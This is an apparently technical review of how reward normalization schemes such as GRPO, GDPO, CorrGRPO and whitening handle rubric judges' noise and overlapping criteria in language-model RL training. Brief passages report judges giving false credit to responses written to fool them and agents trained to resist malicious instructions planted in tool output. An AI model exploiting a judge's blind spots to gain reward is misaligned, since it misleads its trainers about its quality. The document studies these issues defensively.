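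In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge for questions about images and tested it on 1,000 responses that they had constructed to be bad. The judge wrongly gave credit on 1.5% of criteria when the responses were irrelevant, 5.6% when they were wrong but plausible, 11.5% when they never stated a final answer and 18.0% when they were written to fool it. Its accuracy on ordinary responses was 95.0%. With an error rate of 5.6%, 37% of groups of eight failing rollouts would contain at least one false pass.

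Less important criteria may also be harder to judge. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two judges' verdicts on 931 criteria for reports from three research systems. Agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.48 on the lowest-weighted criteria, 0.57 on the middle ones and 0.53 on the highest-weighted. MO-GRPO gives all three bands the same influence, which shifts influence toward the criteria these judges agreed on least. GDPO causes less of this shift because it applies the designer's weights after normalization.

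The effect of a judging error on training depends on whether it repeats. Random false passes land on different kinds of rollouts from one prompt to the next, so they make updates noisier and learning slower without pushing the model in a consistent direction. Repeated mistakes add up because they favor the same behavior each time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives the example of a research report that had to keep all its information within 2019–2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the report based on its declared time frame, although the report relied on evidence from outside it. If the judge does this consistently, training will teach the model to declare a time frame.

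*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such errors, adds that systematic mistakes behave much like noise when the model cannot exploit them to gain reward. It also cites a result that gives a rough idea of how much judge accuracy matters. Training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than it started, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These figures are for overall accuracy. Verdicts on a rarely passed criterion can be far less reliable, as the 1% row above shows, even when the judge is right 98% of the time.

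### The small constant in the denominator

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* relies on the small constant in the denominator to stabilize rewards that hardly vary within a group. This works when all the rewards in a group are equal, because every rollout's distance from the mean is then zero.

The constant added to the standard deviation has almost no effect once a single verdict in the group differs. The smallest non-zero standard deviation of a pass/fail criterion in a group of size G is √(G − 1)/G, which is 0.33 for a group of eight and 0.12 for a group of 64. Adding MO-GRPO's constant of 0.0001 to 0.33 lowers the normalized score of a lone pass by 0.03%, from 2.6458 to 2.6450.

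Graded scores have no such minimum. If a judge rates eight nearly identical answers between 0.70 and 0.72, with a spread of 0.006, normalization multiplies their differences by about 164. On a criterion with a spread of 0.3, it multiplies them by 3.3. The constant matters only when the spread is close to 0.0001. Normalization can therefore magnify errors in finely graded scores much more than errors in pass/fail verdicts.

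### A bound on the noise

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, derive how normalization affects noise for a single reward. They train agents on tasks such as grid puzzles, web shopping and mathematics, and model each recorded reward as a true value plus an error with mean zero and variance σ_e². Let V be the variance of the recorded rewards for one prompt. If K rollouts supply the update, its mean squared distance from the update that infinitely many rollouts would give is at least

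(1/K) × (σ_e²/V) × S

where S is the average squared length of the gradient of a rollout's log-probability, a measure of how strongly one rollout can move the model. As V shrinks, this floor rises.

The floor can rise no higher than S/K. V includes the error variance, so σ_e²/V, which equals one minus the reliability, cannot exceed 1. The floor reaches S/K when the rollouts are equally good and only the errors differ. Without the division by the standard deviation, the corresponding floor is σ_e²S/K, which does not depend on V. Normalization amplifies noise in the sense that it scales even tiny errors to unit variance when nothing else varies.

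A companion theorem limits the update's signal-to-noise ratio to √(K × V)/σ_e. Because V is at least σ_e², this limit never falls below √K, even for pure noise. The proof also gives a tighter limit. Errors with mean zero contribute nothing to the average update, so the true variance can replace V, and the limit becomes √K × T/E in the notation above. This tighter limit falls to zero when the deserved scores are all the same.

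Wang, Gui and colleagues state both results for one reward per prompt, but the results also apply to each criterion here because per-criterion normalization treats each one as a separate reward. Criterion k then adds w_k² × (1 − reliability_k) × S/K to the noise floor, and these amounts add up if the errors on different criteria are independent. In the summed reward, the same criterion adds w_k² × (E_k²/σ²) × S/K, where σ is the spread of the total. A criterion with small true differences and small errors therefore adds little noise to the summed reward, but separate normalization scales its errors up. The argument uses the exact mean and spread, not estimates from a small group, and it doesn't cover repeated mistakes, whose average is not zero.

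Their experiments support the idea that low-variance prompts are poor training material, though they do not test the division itself. Dropping the prompts whose rewards varied least raised average success on four tasks by about 2.4 points under GRPO and 0.8 under Dr. GRPO. A larger gain under GRPO is expected, since of the two only GRPO divides by the standard deviation. But PPO, which does not normalize within groups, gained 6.9 points, so the division cannot be the main reason filtering helps. In a navigation game with a slippery floor, filtering stopped helping once 80% or more of the moves were random, because the rewards then varied mostly by luck.

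### Equalizing scores with the right answers in hand

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, tested a related kind of equalization under ideal conditions. Their judge answers "Yes" or "No" to each criterion, and the score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No". A judge is more decisive on some criteria than on others. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's reward gain as the average score of responses that truly satisfy it minus the average score of those that do not. A criterion with twice the gain counts for twice as much in an equally weighted sum.

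They used the true labels to remove the imbalance, shifting and rescaling each criterion's scores so that failing responses averaged 0 and satisfying ones averaged 1. The table shows the percentage of groups in which the summed reward ranked all responses in the correct order, by number of criteria truly satisfied, before and after this change. It gives results for both the log scores and the judge's plain probability of "Yes".

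| Judge and dataset | Log scores | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.3 → 70.3 | 74.6 → 71.7 |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.9 → 12.4 | 13.5 → 12.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.9 → 79.1 | 85.1 → 82.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 37.0 → 22.0 | 36.1 → 30.6 |

Equalizing made the ranking worse in all eight cases. Verdicts rounded to 0 or 1 changed by less than a point in either direction.

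The loss can be explained by splitting the difference between two responses' rewards into three parts. The first is the base signal, which reflects how many more criteria one response satisfies. The second comes from unequal gains, and it helps or hurts depending on which response satisfies the decisive criteria. The third is leftover variation, meaning how far each score lies from the judge's typical score for a satisfied or unsatisfied criterion. Rescaling removes the second part, but it divides the leftover variation by the gain. The leftover variation therefore grows most on criteria where the judge barely separates good from bad, because their gains are small.

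The loss for the log scores is probably exaggerated. If every response in a group satisfied a criterion, or none did, Fan and colleagues had no gap to measure and left that criterion on its original scale. Log scores have an average gain of about 22 with Mistral-7B, compared with 1 for the rescaled criteria, so leftover variation on the untouched criteria could outweigh the rest. Probabilities run from 0 to 1 either way, so the second column is the fairer test, and it still shows a loss of 0.9 to 5.5 points.

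Fan and colleagues equalized the gap between good and bad responses' scores on each criterion, whereas GDPO and MO-GRPO equalize the spread of all scores. Suppose half the group satisfies each of two criteria. The judge scores good responses an average of 20 points above bad ones on the first criterion and 2 points above on the second. On both criteria, scores also have a spread of 2 points among the good responses and among the bad ones.

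| | Decisive criterion: gap, leftover | Vague criterion: gap, leftover | Leftover relative to the gap for satisfying both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 20, 2 | 2, 2 | 13% |
| Equal gaps | 1, 0.10 | 1, 1 | 50% |
| Equal spreads | 1.96, 0.20 | 0.89, 0.89 | 32% |

Equalizing spreads does less damage than equalizing gaps because the spread includes the leftover variation. Dividing by the spread limits that variation to at most 1, while dividing by a tiny gap can make it arbitrarily large. The study therefore confirms the mechanism but overstates the size of its effect for GDPO.

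Their own remedy clips extreme scores and leaves small ones unchanged. For each prompt, the method pools the scores of all responses on all criteria, splits them into a low and a high cluster, and takes the median of each cluster. It raises every score below the lower median to that median and lowers every score above the upper median to that one. A response's reward is the average of its scores after clipping. Suppose one response scores 3, 3 and −4 on three criteria and another scores −2, −2 and 12. The first satisfies two criteria and the second only one, but the first sums to 2 and the second to 8. The medians are −2 and 3, so after clipping the first sums to 4 and the second to −1.

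Clipping limits how much any criterion can separate two responses, and it doesn't magnify criteria that separate them only slightly. It ranked more groups correctly than the original scores in all four settings, by 0.5 to 5.1 points. Fan and colleagues also used it to train Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria, with eight rollouts per prompt. On WritingBench, which scores from 10 to 100, the untrained model got 43.3. Training raised this to 45.8 with the original scores, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with clipped scores. The trained results are averages over three runs, with a standard deviation between runs of less than half a point for each method. They did not train with per-criterion normalization, so these runs don't compare the two remedies. Clipping also has no effect on a rubric of yes/no verdicts, which contains no extreme scores.

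### When the widest reward is mostly noise

Equalizing influence can also reduce noise. In Ichihara and colleagues' toy problem, only MO-GRPO learned all three rewards because of how the problem was set up. The true values of the 50 options have a standard deviation of 1, and the rewards add very different amounts of noise to them. The second reward also subtracts a tenth of the first, so it includes some of the first reward's noise.

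| Reward | Standard deviation of its own noise | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1% |
| 2 | 1 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 99% |

The reward with the widest spread is almost pure noise, and the one with the narrowest is almost perfect. While the network still picks options evenly, true differences account for 9% of the variance in the plain sum of the rewards and 84% of the variance in the sum of the separately normalized rewards. Under these conditions, a large spread indicates a bad measure, so dividing each reward by its spread is close to the ideal correction.

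Equal influence therefore amplifies noise when the criteria with small spreads are the less reliable ones, as they usually are in a yes/no rubric. If the judge's error rate is constant, a criterion on which nearly all rollouts deserve the same verdict has both a small spread and low reliability, as the table of pass rates shows. The exception is a criterion that the judge decides at random, with even odds, which has a large spread and no reliability. If a rubric combines such a criterion with one that a single rollout in eight truly passes and that the judge scores perfectly, noise makes up 70% of the variance under the plain sum and 50% after normalization.

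### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is a floor f on the spread, so that training divides by s_k or f, whichever is larger. For yes/no criteria in groups of eight, the possible non-zero spreads are 0.33, 0.43, 0.48 and 0.50. A floor of 0.33 changes nothing, while a floor of 0.43 cuts the credit for a lone pass from 3.02 to 2.31. With a floor of 0.50, every pass gets 2.00, which is the plain sum multiplied by two. Raising the floor therefore moves training from per-criterion normalization toward the ordinary reward. For graded scores, a sensible floor is the spread of the judge's errors, which a designer can estimate by having the judge score some responses twice.

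A more exact remedy is to weight each criterion by its reliability, which would be one way to set the weights that Ichihara and colleagues leave to future work. If a criterion has a reliability of 0.5, the best linear estimate of a rollout's true distance from the mean is half the recorded distance. Reliability can be calculated from repeated verdicts, since the error variance of a yes/no criterion is half the rate at which two verdicts disagree. For the uncertain criteria in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, that is half of 11.1%, or 0.056. The total variance is 0.25 in an evenly split group of eight and 0.109 in a group with a lone pass, so the reliabilities are 0.78 and 0.49. Multiplying by these lowers the credit for a lone pass from 1.5 times that of an evenly split criterion to 0.96 times, which almost exactly cancels the extra credit from normalization.

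A weight that stays fixed through training can't account for a criterion's reliability, which changes with the group's pass rate. It also mixes reliability with importance, which the designer's weight already represents.

Verma's book *What Broke & Why* describes separate normalization as "inverse-variance" normalization, which is easy to confuse with inverse-variance weighting, a standard way of handling noisy measurements. That method gives less weight to measurements with a large *error* variance. Separate normalization divides by the total spread, so it also scales down criteria that separate the rollouts well. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses the standard method, weighting ratings by the inverse of the judge's own uncertainty.

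The same paper adds a rule for two judges that disagree. If their ratings of a rollout differ by more than a set threshold, training replaces the rollout's reward with the average of the others, which gives it an advantage of zero. Applied to each criterion separately, this rule could remove a false pass in a group where every response should fail. If the second judge fails the falsely passed response, its verdict would be replaced by the average of the others, which are all failures, and the criterion would no longer affect the advantages. If each judge independently passes 2% of failing responses, both pass the same failing response 0.04% of the time, and the share of groups of eight failing responses with a false pass that remains drops from 15% to 0.3%.

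A second judge may not catch the first one's mistakes, because judges may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels on all seven sets of graded criteria. Shared mistakes could explain this pattern, but the paper notes that errors in the labels could also produce it.

Yu and colleagues use a threshold to guard against a different problem. They stretch each criterion's scores within the group so that small differences count, and without the threshold the best of eight failures would score as a full success.

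- If every score in the group is at or below the threshold, the stretched scores run from 0 to 0.5.
- If every score is above it, they run from 0.5 to 1.
- If the scores fall on both sides, they run from 0 to 1.

With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 become 0, 0.17 and 0.50. Because the method rescales by range, not standard deviation, a lone pass on a yes/no criterion stays at 1 and earns no extra credit. Graded scores are more vulnerable to noise near the threshold, since scores of 0.49 and 0.51 become 0 and 1. The guard can also let a failing response through Yu and colleagues' gate, which cancels the reward if a response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion. If every response in a group fails an essential criterion, the best one is rescaled to exactly 0.5 and passes, provided it scores at least 0.5 on the others. Their full method beat training on final answers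 alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks, but they did not test the guard separately.

The plain sum itself reduces the effect of judge noise when a rubric is long. Bhattarai and colleagues show that if the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and have equal variance, the reward's error variance is that of a single criterion divided by W²/Σw_j², where W is the total weight. This divisor equals the number of criteria when the weights are equal, and it is 6.4 for the seven criteria of the sodium bicarbonate rubric.

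Errors average out under per-criterion normalization, as they do in a plain sum, but criteria on which rollouts don't truly differ contribute more noise. For example, a rubric might have 20 equally weighted criteria and a judge that is wrong 2% of the time in each direction. Half the rollouts deserve to pass each of the first ten criteria, and none deserve to pass any of the other ten. Errors then make up 15% of the variance in the plain sum at any group size. With per-criterion normalization, they make up 20% in groups of eight, 28% in groups of 16 and 47% in groups of 64.

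Averaging across criteria reduces noise less when their errors are correlated. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) proves an upper bound on how often a rubric's combined verdict is wrong, assuming that every criterion carries some information and that errors on different criteria are not too strongly correlated. With 20 equally weighted criteria and independent errors, the average has 5% of the error variance of a single criterion. If the errors on every pair of criteria have a correlation of 0.2, the figure is 24%, and adding more criteria can never bring it below 20%.

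## What happens when criteria overlap

Several criteria may measure nearly the same quality, so a rollout that meets one usually meets the rest. Per-criterion normalization gives each criterion equal influence, so a quality that five criteria measure gets five times as much influence as a quality that only one measures. Other criteria conflict, and their influences cancel.

### Five votes for one quality

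Suppose a medical rubric has five criteria that check, in slightly different words, whether a response advises seeing a doctor, and one that checks whether it gives the correct dose. Half the group passes each criterion, so a pass has a normalized score of +1 and a fail has −1.

| Rollout | Advice (five criteria) | Dose (one criterion) | Sum of normalized scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | +6 |
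| 2 | pass | fail | +4 |
| 3 | fail | pass | −4 |
| 4 | fail | fail | −6 |

Training encourages the wrong dose in rollout 2 and discourages the right one in rollout 3. Summed-reward GRPO gives +1.18, +0.78, −0.78 and −1.18, which are the same numbers divided by 5.1. All six criteria have the same spread, so normalizing each one separately doesn't change their relative weights.

The correlation terms in Ichihara and colleagues' Theorem 2 measure the imbalance. Each advice criterion has a correlation of 1 with four others, so its Z is 4, while the dose criterion's Z is 0. Y, the sum of the Z values, is 20. The dose criterion therefore has a correlation of 1/√(6 + 20) = 0.20 with the advantage, and each advice criterion has a correlation of 5/√26 = 0.98. The toy case in which one reward's standard deviation was five times the other's gave the same correlations, because five identical scores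 with a standard deviation of 1 add up to one score with a standard deviation of 5. Normalization therefore removes the fivefold difference in the toy case but not the equivalent one here.

The imbalance does not need exact duplicates.

| Correlation among the five criteria | Distinct criterion's correlation with the advantage | Each of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
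| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

Under GDPO, a designer who notices the repetition can give each duplicate a fifth of the weight, but MO-GRPO has no weights to adjust. Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation avoids the problem within a dimension because it adds up that dimension's criteria before normalizing.

Criteria that oppose each other lose influence on the update. If three criteria have equal weight, two of them have a correlation of −0.9 with each other, and the third is uncorrelated with both, then the normalized scores of the opposed pair largely cancel. The third criterion has a correlation of 0.91 with the advantage and determines most of the update, while the other two have correlations of only 0.09 each.

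Criteria that repeat each other can also outweigh one that opposes them. Suppose five identical criteria reward completeness and one rewards brevity, and brevity has a correlation of −0.5 with each of the others. Brevity's correlation with the advantage is then (1 − 2.5)/√21, or about −0.33. Training makes the responses longer, even though normalization gave the brevity criterion the same influence as each of the others.

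### How much do real rewards overlap?

During MO-GRPO training on English–Japanese translation, Ichihara and colleagues found that the correlation between the accuracy and readability rewards was negative but far from −1, and that it weakened as training went on. They connect this with the stable updates they observed. But their experiment could not have shown an imbalance from overlap, which requires at least three rewards. With only two, Theorem 2 gives both the same correlation with the advantage, whatever their relationship.

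Criteria have more chances to overlap in larger training mixtures. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists pairs that can correlate: length with correctness in mathematics or code, rubric scores with instruction-following checks, and a learned reward model's score with both rubric scores and length. Verma also blamed closely related reward parts for the failure of separate normalization on the search agent.

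Logical dependence does not guarantee a strong correlation. Hu and colleagues trained a model to write programs with two yes/no rewards, one for running without errors and one for passing every test. A program must run to pass, so the second reward implies the first. If the shares of the group that run and pass are p_run and p_pass, the correlation is

√[ p_pass(1 − p_run) / (p_run(1 − p_pass)) ]

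After about 100 steps, 92–96% of programs ran, and the pass rate then rose from about 0.36 to 0.54. With a run rate of 0.94, the formula gives a correlation between running and passing that rises from 0.19 to 0.27. Nearly every program ran, so knowing that a program ran did little to predict whether it passed. These estimates are rough because the formula applies to one group and the rates are averages over many, but Hu and colleagues also measured a rising correlation.

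### GRPO and GDPO on overlapping rewards

*MemCalib* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a test with rewards that overlap by construction. It trains assistants that receive stored facts about a user along with each question. The target for each fact is to ignore it, use it as limited support, or let it determine part of the answer. A judge decides which of these the response actually did. Each of the nine combinations of target and actual use has its own reward component.

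For facts that the model should ignore, one component rewards the share it ignored, and another penalizes the share it used as support. If no rollout in the group lets such a fact determine the answer, the two shares add up to 1, so the two components are perfectly correlated. GDPO then counts the same distinction twice, as does the plain sum.

The table compares both methods with the checkpoint they started from. The calibration score runs from 0 to 100, and each one-level error halves a response's score. The other columns show the percentage of responses that used at least one fact too much or too little. All figures are averages over three seeds.

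| Model | Score: GRPO / GDPO | Too much: start / GRPO / GDPO | Too little: start / GRPO / GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.61 / 72.25 | 32.8 / 35.8 / 24.8 | 50.2 / 19.4 / 24.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 77.21 / 76.98 | 23.1 / 28.1 / 27.3 | 35.1 / 10.1 / 12.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 78.25 / 79.39 | 24.1 / 26.8 / 25.0 | 26.4 / 10.1 / 10.9 |

Scores differed clearly only on the first model, but on all three, GDPO produced less over-use and more under-use than GRPO. The two errors trade off because a model that trusts its memory more makes more of one and fewer of the other. On two of the three models, GDPO still left over-use above the starting level.

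Cao and colleagues also tested the Qwen3-8B models, without further training, on 150 questions from another benchmark for the use of personal preferences. The starting checkpoint used 71.4% of the preferences correctly. The GDPO model scored about the same, at 71.9%, while the GRPO model scored lower, at 64.6%.

The paper's own method normalizes the nine components as GDPO does, then concentrates each component's credit on the tokens that the stored facts influenced. It scored 79.54, 79.00 and 81.12 on the three models. Without the concentration step, the method is the same as GDPO, so that step added 7.3 points on Qwen3-8B, more than the 4.6-point difference between GDPO and GRPO.

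He et al. compared GRPO and GDPO with two rewards per task. Their method, SAW, multiplies each reward's contribution by its share of the total coefficient of variation, and it can run on top of either. The tool-calling figures are accuracy on the Berkeley leaderboard. The summary scores are the sum of a judge's scores for quality and conciseness, with a maximum of 20.

| Task and model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO with SAW |
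|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5B | 31.25% | 32.55% | 33.82% | 33.53% | 34.02% |
| Tool calling, 3B | 34.57% | 36.27% | 35.58% | 36.35% | 36.62% |
| Summaries, 1.5B | 14.69 | 18.20 | 18.80 | 18.80 | 19.07 |

GDPO beat GRPO on the smaller tool-calling model and lost to it on the larger one, by about a point or less each time. The scores that He and colleagues report are averages over four evaluation runs, so they do not show how much a second training run would differ. I would treat the results as a tie. The experiment used only two rewards, so it cannot show an imbalance from overlap.

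### Correlations in the divisor

Hu and colleagues propose a different response to overlap in CorrGRPO, which they published in September 2026. They start from an identity. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the covariances between its parts, including each part's covariance with itself, so the GRPO advantage for K rewards is

A_i = (r_i − μ) / √( sum of Cov(R_l, R_m) over all pairs l, m )

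When the rewards rise and fall together, the covariances are positive, the divisor grows and the group's advantages shrink. When the rewards oppose each other, the divisor shrinks and the advantages grow. GRPO thus already adjusts to overlap, but each covariance equals the correlation multiplied by both spreads, so the adjustment mostly reflects the rewards with large spreads. CorrGRPO puts the correlations themselves in the divisor:

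A_i = (r_i − μ) / √( sum of ρ_lm over all pairs l, m )

In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.9, and a third reward correlates at 0.1 with both. As the third reward's standard deviation grows from 1 to 5, the GRPO advantage of a rollout that scores one point above the group mean falls from 0.44 to 0.18, while its CorrGRPO advantage stays at 0.44.

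CorrGRPO changes only the divisor, so it multiplies all of a group's GRPO advantages by the same positive number and leaves the relative weights of the criteria the same. In the medical example, rollout 3 would still have a negative advantage, and the dose criterion would still have a correlation of 0.20. CorrGRPO does change how much one prompt's group counts relative to another's.

Hu and colleagues point out that duplicating a reward under CorrGRPO does not double the advantage. The same is true under GRPO, because doubling every total also doubles σ. The two methods differ more when there is a single reward, because the sum of correlations is then 1 and CorrGRPO becomes r_i − μ, which is Dr. GRPO. In general, CorrGRPO is Dr. GRPO divided by a number that depends on how many rewards vary and how strongly they correlate. In the experiment with running and passing, the rise in correlation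 from 0.19 to 0.27 would increase that divisor by less than 4%, so most of the difference from GRPO must come from leaving out σ.

The correlation divisor also protects poorly against inflated advantages when opposed rewards nearly cancel. In the earlier group where GRPO turned a lead of 0.02 into an advantage of +1.73, CorrGRPO still gives +0.82, because it enlarges a group's update when criteria disagree. DVAO shrinks the update when criteria disagree, and it kept the advantage at +0.02.

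In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues train four Qwen coding models on 2,641 LeetCode problems. The reward has seven parts, and the largest weights are 0.60 for passing every test, 0.30 for resembling the structure of the reference solution, and 0.25 for running without errors. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four programming benchmarks.

| Model size | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
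|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.84 | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5B | 32.48 | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3B | 41.93 | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7B | 47.64 | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

The seven rewards included four that form a chain from valid syntax to passing every test. Normalizing each reward separately, as GDPO does, made almost no difference at three of the four sizes, where GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other. At the largest size, GDPO led by 1.6 points. CorrGRPO had the highest average at all four sizes.

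CorrGRPO's lead varies a lot between benchmarks. On the 228 held-out LeetCode problems, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 55 with CorrGRPO, 36 with GRPO and 37 with GDPO. The smallest model solved 9 with CorrGRPO, 7 with GRPO and 8 with GDPO. On LiveCodeBench, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse with CorrGRPO (10.3%) than with GRPO (13.1%), and slightly worse than it had before training.

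A side experiment suggests how much such scores vary by chance. Hu and colleagues replaced the divisor in GDPO's batch step with a correlation-based one. The change multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it should affect little beyond the step size, yet the average fell from 48.88 to 48.21 and the score on one benchmark fell by 2.4 points. Gaps of a point or two in the main table are therefore weak evidence, but the 4.2-point lead over GRPO at the largest size is harder to attribute to chance.

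CorrGRPO's smaller step size may explain part of its lead. The largest weight in the coding reward is 0.60 and each part runs from 0 to 1, so no weighted part can have a standard deviation much above 0.3. Unless some parts are negatively correlated, CorrGRPO's advantages are at most about 0.3 times GRPO's. Hu and colleagues observe that CorrGRPO keeps the model's outputs varied for longer, especially in coding and one agent task, and suggest that this helps it find better answers. Smaller updates could also keep outputs varied for longer. The coding comparison doesn't include Dr. GRPO, so it can't separate the effect of the correlations from that of dropping the division by σ.

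The other two experiments compare CorrGRPO only with GRPO, not with GDPO. In tool calling, CorrGRPO's average score was 1.8 to 2.7 points higher than GRPO's on three models. In the agent experiments, one reward is for finishing the user's task and the other is for resisting malicious instructions planted in the tools' output. On AgentDojo, the training environment, the combined score rose from 60.1% to 89.6% for the 3-billion-parameter model but fell from 80.3% to 79.6% for an 8-billion-parameter one. These results don't show whether CorrGRPO handles opposed rewards better than per-criterion normalization does.

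### Removing what the other scores predict

Whitening directly changes the relative weights of overlapping criteria. It transforms a set of scores so that each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. Xia and colleagues use Cholesky whitening, which takes the scores in a fixed order and keeps only the part of each that the earlier ones do not predict.

Residual Semantic Dimension Completion (RSDC) is a method for addressing qualities that a rubric leaves out. A prompt's rubric covers only two to five of the method's dimensions, so RSDC adds a score from a reward model trained to predict which responses people prefer. That score partly repeats the rubric, so simply adding the two would reward the shared part twice.

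1. Normalize each rubric dimension and the preference score within the group.
2. Put the preference score last in the order.
3. Predict each score from the ones before it, with a linear formula fitted to their correlations, and subtract the prediction.
4. Rescale each remainder to a spread of 1, average the results with equal weights and normalize again within the group.

Xia and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on chat prompts. The table shows its Arena-Hard score at the best checkpoint and its average score over steps 400 to 600.

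| Reward | Best checkpoint | Late average |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric only, weighted sum | 70.79 | 67.41 |
| Preference score only | 78.03 | 77.08 |
| Rubric total plus preference score | 79.00 | 78.12 |
| Dimensions and preference score, each normalized | 79.03 | 78.13 |
| RSDC | 81.20 | 79.58 |

Normalizing each part separately did no better than simple addition. Whitening added about 1.5 points to either. Xia and colleagues credit the removal of the overlap, but the gain may instead come from the extra weight RSDC gives the preference score. For a single rubric score x and a preference score y, both normalized and with a correlation of 0.5, RSDC adds x to (y − 0.5x)/0.87, which comes to 0.42x + 1.15y. If a rollout is one standard deviation below the mean on the rubric and one above on preference, plain addition gives it 0 and RSDC gives it +0.73. Whitening therefore favors the preference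 score when the two disagree, and that score was by far the better training signal on its own. A run that simply gave it a larger weight would test this explanation, but the comparison does not include one. The results also cover only one model and one kind of task.

Bai and colleagues apply whitening to training that mixes many tasks and rewards. They normalize each reward, whiten the results, add them up, and then apply GDPO's batch step. The correlations between rewards shift as the model changes, so they keep a running estimate of them. They whiten only the rewards that apply to a given rollout.

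Whitening is meant to handle near-duplicate criteria, but they are also its hardest case. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that whitening and adding is equivalent to training on a weighted sum of the raw rewards in which some weights can be negative, whereas all the weights are positive without whitening. Suppose two normalized rewards have a correlation of 0.9 and stated weights of 1 and 0.5. Symmetric whitening, which treats all the rewards alike instead of ordering them, changes the weights to 1.33 and −0.25. Training then rewards the model for doing worse on the second reward whenever the first stays the same. In the two-score version of RSDC, the rubric's weight becomes negative when the correlation between the rubric and preference scores exceeds 0.71.

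Whitening also magnifies what is left after the subtraction. With a correlation of 0.9, the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.44, so rescaling multiplies it by 2.3. If the two criteria measure the same thing, the remainder is mostly the judge's inconsistency.

For the rubric with five near-duplicates, whitening corrects only part of the imbalance. The table assumes a correlation of 0.9 among the five.

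| Method | Distinct criterion's correlation with the advantage | Each near-duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Per-criterion normalization | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Symmetric whitening | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Merge the five, then normalize | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Whitening gives each of the five overlapping criteria its own score with a spread of 1, so together they still account for five sixths of the variance. Merging them first gives the two qualities equal influence, but this requires recognizing that the five belong together. Xia and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to sort the criteria.

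Whitening is less risky when used to inspect a training run. In Xia and colleagues' run on the weighted sum, the communication-style score seemed to stagnate, but it clearly fell once whitening removed the part that the other dimensions predicted. They traced the fall to criteria about conciseness, which hold a third of that dimension's weight and whose scores had been dropping steadily.
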